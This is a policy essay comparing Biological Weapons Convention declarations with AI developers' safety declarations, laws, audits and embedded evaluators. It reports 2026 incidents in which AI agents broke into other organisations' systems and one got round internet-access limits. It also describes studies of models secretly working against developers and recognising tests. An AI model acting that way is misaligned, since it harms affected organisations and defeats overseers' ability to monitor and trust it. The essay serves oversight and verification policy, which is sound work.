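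Some of these uses are sensible. Software could read every return each year and compare it with scientific papers, trade records and old returns, which few governments have the staff to do. This might reveal a discrepancy like the one over Iraq's growth media sooner. But a secret laboratory leaves little trace in public data, and analysing data doesn't give inspectors the right to enter a suspicious building. The same tools could also help a cheating government write a detailed false return that stays consistent from year to year, which would remove one of the few obstacles to lying.

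A clean result from such a system could give false comfort if nobody knew how many cheats it missed. At the December event, an NGO representative asked how anyone would ensure that AI was effective for verification and how to maintain confidence in it. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided the questions.

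## What AI developers and governments declare about safety practice

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, also report on their own conduct. Most publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches certain thresholds. With a new model they usually release a system card, a report on how they tested it and what they found. For years outsiders had no right to check any of this. Some US states have since made some of this reporting compulsory and false statements in it punishable, and in September 2026 several companies promised to allow outside checks.

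### Promises that nobody has to check

A company can change a safety framework that it wrote itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its framework on 24 February 2026. In the old version, it pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

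There is a reasonable case for the change, since a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic gave up a firm promise, so anyone who now judges it against its current framework would approve conduct that the previous one ruled out. The new version also relies on published risk reports, which give outsiders more information, and an outside group has since begun reviewing part of one.

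On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a newer promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the arrangement.

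Nearly all of what developers and governments declare concerns procedure. The main exception is a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It appears in the accord text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Several of the signatories' models had already hacked or accessed systems in unintended ways that year.

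Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal duties. It also names no common auditor and no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet and work out standards themselves, though they agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the next day that the accord "should give people more confidence" that each company's technology will work as intended. No auditor had yet reported under the accord, so the promise was the only new evidence. Remarks like his might start to create false comfort, although nothing suggests that anyone took fewer precautions because of this one.

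Governments declare much less about their own use of AI. The accord covers only companies, and California's main AI safety law leaves out risks from lawful federal activity. A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring's summary does not indicate that the report will cover the government's own safety practice.

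### What an outsider can check in a system card

System cards mix several kinds of claims. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which covers two models released in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both claims report results, and an outsider would need the model without safeguards to test either. The second also depends on where Anthropic set the threshold, which a reader could dispute while accepting every measurement in the card.

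California now prescribes the minimum that such a report must contain. Its legislators passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and a company can meet the requirement with a system card. The required entries differ a great deal in how far an outsider can test them:

| What the developer must publish | Sort of claim | What an outsider could check |
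|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and types of output | Plain information | Nearly all of it, by using the model |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Company policy | Whether the released model observes the restrictions |
| Summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk | Procedure | Very little without internal records |
| Results of those assessments | Result | Some of it, by repeating tests on the released model |
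| How far outside evaluators were involved | Procedure | Most of it, if the evaluators are free to answer |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Procedure | Very little without internal records |

The entries that are easiest to check matter least for safety. The entry on outside evaluators is useful because it names or implies people who took part in the evaluation and could contradict the company. It is much less useful if their contracts forbid them to speak.

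Repeating a test also has limits. A company may have tested an earlier version of the model, or tested the model without the filters that the public version has. If an outsider gets a different result, the company can truthfully reply that the outsider tested a different system.

### Laws against false statements

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. Without naming or scoring any company, the Legislature explained that such frameworks were already normal practice but that not all companies were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

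The law makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a large developer doesn't follow its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

But a developer can still weaken its framework to avoid violating it. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but gives no official the power to reject the justification. A cautious company lawyer might also recommend vague promises, since a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the company had broken them. The law could therefore make frameworks both more truthful and less demanding.

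The penalty is small for these companies. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. Being found to have lied about safety would probably cost a company much more in lost customers and lawsuits, so the fine may matter mainly because it gives the Attorney General a reason to investigate.

Legislators had weakened the bill before they passed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of models in internal use confidential.

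The good-faith exemption is reasonable, because a company can be honestly wrong about a system it doesn't fully understand. But it means the Attorney General must find out what the company knew when it made the statement. Company records are one source of evidence. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

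Employees are another source of information about safety practice. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a complaint. These provisions don't cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for assessing or managing risk, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

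New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, comes into force on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, explains that the final amendment brought several definitions closer to California's and created an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. New York could therefore tighten the requirements without a new law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's, but that the law exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

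The act bans materially false or misleading statements in required documents, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which describes it before that amendment. Again, only the Attorney General can enforce it, and the risk-management publisher IRMI points out that private citizens can't sue. New York has no whistleblower provisions, so its Attorney General will have the same problem as California's in proving what a company knew, but without that help from insiders.

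### Audits that the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) goes further. Large developers must commission an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, and neither of the other two states requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
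| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours in the Senate's text |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes, broader than California's |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, more for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

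The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the New York figure of $1 million from the trade publication CIO Dive.

The bill that the Illinois Senate passed sets out how an audit should work, though the enacted wording may differ in places. The auditor has access to everything reasonably necessary, including material that the developer redacted for the public. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no notes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must report any material departure from the rules, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

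An audit would check procedural declarations, because the auditor can ask for the company's records. But the auditor would assess only whether the company had followed its own framework, so a developer could pass every year with a framework that set its danger thresholds too high.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The conflict-of-interest rules help, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

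On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, from 2029 anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register, keep reports for at least ten years, and turn down work where a business interest would probably affect their judgment. Auditors may not review their own earlier work. Under a second, voluntary tier, the state will be able to certify some auditors as Independent Verification Organizations.

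CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the bills, argued that the state can't let the industry "grade its own homework". But the laws still allow a company to assess itself. Its incentive to hire an auditor is that an audit can reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm. This could work well if courts give credit only for thorough audits, but otherwise companies would have good reason to look for easy ones.

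Nine days later Newsom ordered agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of stationing certified auditors inside frontier AI companies.

The European Union has the most direct powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act (2024) has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots), evaluate the models itself, and fine the companies. An official who doubts a statement in a system card could therefore examine the model. None of the three American states gives its officials an equivalent power. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme for the federal government to examine frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring describe it as voluntary.

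### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match a pledge Anthropic had just made to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Embedded evaluators could in principle see far more than outsiders who receive a finished model to test.

Anthropic's best-documented arrangement is with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and investigates how they misbehave. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space, and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly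 dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

That last right is valuable because readers normally can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. If METR objects to some redactions but not others, that is modest evidence that the others are justified.

Other evaluators have much less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit group that works on biological threats, is on that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If an unfavourable review were never published, the public could not tell whether it had been blocked or was only late. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after this review.

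Evaluators' independence is also a problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. The firm might also have trouble under California's new rules for auditors, which refer to business interests as well as financial ones.

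OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, which are meant to show whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

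Apollo's assignment shows what checking a result can involve. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would miss most of them.

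Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but not findings that are merely unwelcome. If employees tell Apollo something it can't establish independently, it may publish the point only with OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, the point stays unpublished, but Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

Critics say the programme as a whole breaks Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and may talk only to certain staff. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety commitments, which is what the Illinois auditors are supposed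 to do.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that when he left, outside assessors had been haggling with the company over small improvements in access, and that no colleague could tell him why this was necessary after Altman's promise. The main restrictions are in terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published, so the criticism doesn't rest on the word of dismissed researchers, who may judge their former employer harshly.

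OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, and that it worked out the rules with the evaluators to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. According to thezvi, who finds the claim about the accord plausible, OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord calls only for an independent evaluator to assess whether controls work, and sets no minimum level of access. On the published terms, OpenAI has probably met the accord but not yet Altman's stronger pledge. It could still do so, since it calls this a first phase and plans a second Transluce study with broader access in early 2027.

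Outside pressure seems to have improved Anthropic's terms for evaluators. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks then said that Anthropic had become more open, and the company announced METR's terms the same week. The timing is consistent with publicity having helped, but the negotiations may already have been heading that way.

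### How the incidents of 2026 became public

During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set. These cases are a useful test of disclosure because each developer knew, or could have discovered, something the public did not know.

| What happened | When | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
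| OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Three days |
| Claude models got into three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest tests |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | OpenAI, by 25 September | Not clear |
| An OpenAI agent in training got round limits on its internet access | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | Five days at most |

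An honest declaration can't be more accurate than the company's own monitoring. OpenAI reports in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in four days earlier. If OpenAI had declared on 17 July that its agents had attacked nobody, the statement would have been sincere but false.

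Anthropic's case took much longer to come out. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but were not. Anthropic disclosed this two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. The Hugging Face incident may have prompted Anthropic to re-examine its own tests. If so, Hugging Face's openness as a victim helped expose a second company's failure.

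News reports differ on which incident they connect with OpenAI's decision in September to pause training of its latest models. The Associated Press connected it with the probing of government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), connected it with the incident of 20 September. In either case, OpenAI announced the pause itself, even though it meant halting work on its most valuable products.

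Developers were therefore willing to disclose some embarrassing facts that no law clearly required them to disclose. But these are only the cases that became public. A developer could much more easily conceal an incident that harmed nobody outside the company, or that the affected organisation never noticed, and outsiders cannot tell how many such incidents there were.

Outside investigators later added detail. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published findings on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about six weeks after it happened. By early October, METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, has opened an investigation of the industry too. It can legally demand documents, so it doesn't need a company's invitation.

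California's reporting rules may not have covered any of the four incidents. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by its consequences, such as death or injury, or harm from a catastrophe that threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. A break-in at a technology company would not normally qualify. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. It is unclear whether that category includes an agent that bypasses its limits while trying to finish an unrelated task.

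The deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. New York's original definition of an incident was broader. According to JD Supra, it covered evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, including from autonomous behaviour or failed safeguards. The final amendment brought the state's definitions closer to California's and probably narrowed this one.

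The public may not learn about an incident even after it is reported. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, along with companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally. From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature a yearly summary, but it will combine the reports and won't identify the companies that filed them.

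## Which lessons carry over to AI safety declarations

People who compare biological weapons with AI argue by analogy that unverified declarations about AI safety will fail as those under the Convention did, and that the remedy is verification. Both fields are dual-use and rely on self-reports, and rivals in both have reasons to cheat. Under the Convention, unverified declarations exposed little cheating and deterred little, if any.

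The premises are roughly true, though each needs some adjustment. The bigger problem is that inspection would be a weaker remedy for AI. Inspectors who confirmed everything in a developer's safety report might still not know whether the model was safe, whereas confirming a state's whole BWC return would have answered the main question about that state.

### Authors who draw the comparison

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) drew lessons for AI from five security arrangements covering nuclear energy, American and Russian nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, arms exports and biological weapons. Their first lesson is that verification is essential. They write that the Convention failed to detect Biopreparat because it had no robust verification and relied on self-reporting.

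The lack of verification is a stronger part of that explanation than the reliance on self-reporting. States filed no returns until the treaty had been in force for 12 years, so for most of the Soviet violation there was no self-reporting to rely on.

In the study's other cases, inspectors were less effective than the lesson suggests. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined a treaty whose members can't refuse a short-notice inspection. But the IAEA could follow up the tip about Iran. Its inspectors found Iran in breach, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States had no inspectorate to send and had to negotiate for access. Wasil and colleagues report suspected or proven violations in all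 five arrangements, so their cases support a more modest claim, that inspectors make a tip much more useful.

An article in Uppsala University's AMC Insights series (2026) compares the Convention with military AI and finds the parallels discouraging. Developers can build an autonomous weapon on civilian hardware, and the major powers that resisted inspections in 2001 now resist binding rules on such weapons. The article concludes that verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable, and that this moment passed after the Cold War. Iraq is a counterexample, since it admitted inspectors in 1991 because it had lost a war, not out of trust. But nobody can impose inspectors on the United States or China.

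A commenter on the forum post *Lessons for AI Governance* is more hopeful. He points out that the discovery of Soviet cheating was one reason governments wanted a protocol in the 1990s, so states can change their minds about what is in their interest. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when the leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems and, within weeks, promised to admit outside evaluators.

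Membership of an agreement is weak evidence of good conduct in either field. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that any party may leave the Convention on three months' notice and that none ever has. A state that cheats has little reason to leave a treaty that doesn't inspect it, and leaving would attract attention. An AI company that breaks a voluntary accord has similar reasons to stay in it.

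### Whether the premises hold

*Dual Use Deception* says that nobody had systematically studied how differences among dual-use technologies affect the prospects for cooperation. In biology, the same equipment can serve peaceful or military purposes depending on what people intend to do with it, and a government can keep those intentions secret. AI has this problem too, since an army can retrain a logistics model to pick targets. But some of the dangers that safety reports cover are properties of the model itself, such as whether it can help a novice build a weapon. An evaluator with access can test for these by putting the same question to the model a thousand times.

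Making sense of the answers is harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside but carried different warheads. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, the SS-20, and trained inspectors could tell them apart by physical measurement. Inspectors have no comparable way to tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one. Researchers are trying to interpret models' internal workings, but according to the paper, their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

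The premise about self-reports is now only partly true of companies, because of new laws and embedded evaluators. A government can also fine a company, whereas a state answers at most to other states. The Convention is therefore a better guide to what governments declare about their own AI, especially military AI, than to a company's system card.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. It rates whether states could verify various AI agreements today and after five years of serious effort. The rating for rules about computing in data centres rises from "no" to "yes". The rating for rules about AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited", because the necessary inspections would be too intrusive for armies to accept. The "yes" for data centres is a forecast about equipment that nobody has yet installed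 at scale, although it rests on several pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres.

The incentive to cheat is probably stronger in AI. Most armies never had much use for biological weapons, while the commercial and military rewards of advanced AI could be enormous. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, mentions the size of the market but adds that a superintelligent system that escaped control would kill its owners along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its enemies. This difference should discourage cheating, but only among people who believe the danger is real, and a developer that skips a safety test has presumably convinced itself that the test was unnecessary.

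Cheating on safety practice can also be much smaller in scale than the Soviet biological weapons program, for which the Soviet Union had to hide dozens of sites. A developer that is late with a product can cut a three-week test to four days, and very few people need to know about it.

### When every word is true

If inspectors confirmed that a state's return listed every laboratory, described the work in each accurately and was right that there was no weapons programme, other governments would know what they most wanted to know. Auditors could likewise confirm everything in an AI developer's procedural declaration: that it ran every test in its safety framework, recorded the results honestly and switched on every safeguard. The model may still be dangerous, because the tests may be poor at finding danger.

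Like declarations about AI safety practice, BWC returns partly describe procedure, but their central claim is about a result, the absence of a weapons programme. A government knows whether that claim is true, whereas an AI developer may not know whether its model is safe.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses how to check that a developer follows its safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A safety case may argue that the system isn't capable enough to cause one, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that other AI systems already considered trustworthy have vouched for it.

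Inspectors could rerun parts of the training on computers that both sides trust and compare the results with the declaration. They could require the developer to record experiments in a log that nobody can secretly alter. If the developer keeps the model in a few secure data centres, inspectors could check that the promised filters are running there. Much of this technology is immature, so for now inspectors would have to read the code themselves. Scher and Thiergart expect the approach to work once engineers have developed the tools, but add that somebody still has to ensure the safety cases are good.

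*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction. It says inspectors might be able to confirm beyond doubt that a model scores below a set threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, but it leaves to others the question of whether such a score means the model is safe enough.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a model is safe to release. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A developer could choose the format that gave the better score and still truthfully declare that it had tested the model. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), safety scores often rise because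 models become more capable in general, so a developer can present general gains in capability as progress on safety.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that biological inspectors face with staff but not with microbes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research evaluated Claude 4.6, the model often stated that it was probably in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not be reliable evidence of how the model would behave outside a test.

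### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Of 100 new models, 20 are dangerous. All the developers declare that they followed a certain safety procedure, but only 60% did, and that share is the same for safe and dangerous models. The procedure catches 30% of the dangerous models that go through it, and the developers fix those.

Of the 20 dangerous models, 12 go through the procedure, which catches 3.6 of them on average. That leaves 16.4. In general,

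share still dangerous = share dangerous at first × (1 − compliance rate × catch rate)

| | Procedure catches 30% | Procedure catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of developers follow it | 16.4% | 10.4% |
| All developers follow it | 14% | 4% |

With a procedure that catches 30% of dangerous models, perfect verification would make every developer comply but lower the share of dangerous models only to 14%. A procedure that caught 80% of them would lower the share to 10.4%, even if 40% of developers kept lying about their compliance. Raising the catch rate from 30% to 50% would lower the share as much as ending all the cheating.

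Better tests help more than better compliance here because compliance starts at 60% and has less room to improve. When compliance starts lower, raising it can help more. If only 20% of developers followed a procedure that catches 80% of dangerous models, 16.8% of models would remain dangerous, and full compliance would cut that to 4%. Each improvement also increases the benefit of the other. Inspectors who raised compliance from 60% to 100% would reduce the share of dangerous models by 2.4 percentage points with the weak procedure and by 6.4 points with the strong one.

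The case for better tests is stronger if cheating is unrelated to danger, but the history of the Convention is a reason to doubt that it is, since the states with the most to hide filed the least honest returns. Suppose the 60 developers who comply have 6 of the dangerous models and the 40 who cheat have the other 14. The weak procedure then leaves 18.2% of models dangerous. Ending the cheating would now help more than improving the test, because full compliance with the weak procedure lowers the figure to 14%, while a procedure that catches 80% of the dangerous models tested lowers it to 15.2%.

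Even a verified declaration can justify little confidence that a model is safe. If an auditor confirms that a developer followed the weak procedure and found nothing, and the procedure never raises false alarms, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 20% to about 15%. With the strong procedure, it would fall to about 5%.

Developers can estimate what share of common faults their tests catch, but nobody knows the share for the worst dangers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one method for common faults. The developer takes users' conversations with earlier models, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply and checks the replies for bad behaviour. After release, it can compare the forecast with what happened. The method is hardest to apply to agents that use outside tools, because the testers must recreate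 whatever the tools were connected to. It also reveals little about catastrophes that have never occurred. For such dangers, developers could plant known faults in copies of a model and report how many their testers found. Including this figure in a declaration would be more useful than listing more tests.

### What is easier to check in AI

There are fewer AI safety declarations to read than declarations under the Convention. The Convention has 189 parties, while six companies signed the White House accord, so a small team of specialists could study every major developer's reports line by line. International inspectors already handle much larger workloads. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (AMC Insights, 2026). But the list of developers may not stay short. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated that the best closed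 models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. A given level of capability may therefore be limited to a handful of companies for only about a year.

AI development also leaves detailed records. Computers can log each training run and test, with the time and the exact model version. An inspector can also repeat some of the computation, whereas nobody could rerun a year's work at a Soviet institute. But the developer keeps the logs, so they are strong evidence only if the developer couldn't have altered them or left out a run.

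Hidden work is harder to rule out. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must establish four things: that declared work happened as described, that it met the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no secret data centres. A sensible cheat will exploit the weakest check, so excellent audits of declared models are of limited use if nobody looks for undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cluster of 5,000 advanced chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A government could probably hide a cluster of that size, and could link several of them to train one large model.

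Chips are easier to track. Fewer than 20 plants in the world make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors could compare the makers' sales with what a government declares, as they did with Iraq's growth media. This would help most in detecting secret training runs. It would reveal almost nothing about whether a developer had skipped a safety test, because a test uses far less computing power than a training run.

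AI staff can also speak out more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could. A Soviet scientist who wanted to tell the West about Biopreparat had to defect. AI researchers in most countries can resign, join a competitor or criticise their old employer in public, as the researchers dismissed by OpenAI did. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the few methods that are ready to use now, though they can't say how well these would work against a government that picked a small and loyal team. A national AI project with security clearances would be much more like Biopreparat in this respect than today's companies are.

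### What is harder to check

The objection that declarations would expose secrets, which helped to defeat the 2001 protocol, is stronger for AI than it was for biology. A laboratory's address is worth little to a competitor, but Baker and colleagues' scheme would require developers to declare their models, training data and code, which are worth billions of dollars and may matter to national security. The scheme would protect these secrets with confidential computing. Both sides put encrypted material into a secure machine, which runs only a program that both have inspected and outputs only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the existing versions, so a government would be taking a real risk if it put its best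 model into one.

AI also changes too quickly for an annual declaration. Many states struggle to submit the Convention's forms on time, even though the forms haven't changed since 2011. A developer may release, alter and withdraw a model between one April deadline and the next. Wasil and colleagues think an international AI body would need strong technical staff to keep up, but admit that such people might not want a job that was only policing. A declaration for each release or major internal use would suit AI better than an annual one, but would require much more paperwork.

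Finally, people can copy models. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall every copy, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves could do the same with stolen weights, though no confirmed theft was known as of December 2025. Microbes multiply too, but moving them takes some skill and physical access. Even a truthful statement about safeguards covers only the copies the developer controls, so a statement about an open-weight model may be out of date within days.

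### Readers, questions and labels

Someone should be assigned to read each declaration and given enough time to do it properly. Under the Convention, the ISU may not analyse the returns, and only 7% of the officials in its poll regularly read those of other states. The International Science Council proposes a body that would assess compliance with the Convention and analyse data, with an appeals process for states that dispute its findings. For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes compulsory audits of the most powerful models and of their developers' security and management, under a network of government safety institutes. The reader also needs options between ignoring an oddity and accusing someone of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and only then stronger measures such as a temporary pause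 in computing.

Close scrutiny of declarations may discourage people from filing them. Interviewees in the Johns Hopkins study feared this would happen if follow-up questions became an audit. Suppose 20 developers file under light rules and readers find a real fault in 10% of the reports, which is two reports. Under stricter rules only 12 file, but readers find faults in 30% of the reports, or 3.6 on average. The stricter rules do better in this invented example, but they could do worse if the eight developers that dropped out had the most serious problems. A legislature can solve this problem for companies by making the reports compulsory. Governments can't compel each other so easily, so it may be wise for them to keep a simple form that everyone files and add stricter checks for those who agree to them. NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* recommends a similar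 middle ground between the present returns and full verification.

Where possible, the questions should have answers that someone else can contradict, as Iraq's suppliers could contradict its declarations. An AI developer could report how much computing power it used to train a model, and a regulator could compare that figure with the records of the company that owns the data centre. The developer could also name the outside evaluators, the version of the model they received and the dates of their work, and the evaluators could file the same facts separately.

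Developers may concentrate on whatever is easy to check, which in system cards is often what matters least for safety. Cross-checks work best for finding out whether a developer is honest and keeps good records. The form still needs harder questions about how well the tests work, even if the reader has to judge those answers without a second source.

Every declaration should also state what nobody checked. UN inspectors in Iraq reported what they could not account for, and this kept some governments from relaxing too early. In a system card, developers could mark each claim as tested only by them, also tested by an outsider, or untested. They could also record whether the model had its usual tools and filters during the test and whether it showed signs of recognising the test. A declaration without such labels can omit whole subjects unnoticed. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control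 Regimes* points out that safety work has concentrated on engineered pandemics, while chemical weapons, improvised explosives and radiological devices get much less systematic attention.

A public list of untested dangers could help an attacker decide what to try. Developers can reduce that risk by naming broad subjects in public and giving the details to a regulator. Some readers will ignore labels that mark a subject as untested, but the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin suggests that leaving readers to notice missing subjects themselves would be worse.

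### Penalties, insiders and precautions

South Africa faced almost no consequences for its false return, and false statements about AI safety should carry heavier penalties. However, a company that fears a fine will write vaguely or say as little as the law allows. Regulators can limit this by asking for specific facts, such as how many days a test lasted, and by letting developers correct honest mistakes without punishment. The penalty should fall on people who knew the answer was false, and be large enough to matter to a very rich company. When governments make declarations to each other, there is usually no court to penalize false ones, and the Convention's members have seldom been willing even to complain about a false return. Strict penalties are therefore more realistic in national laws than in treaties.

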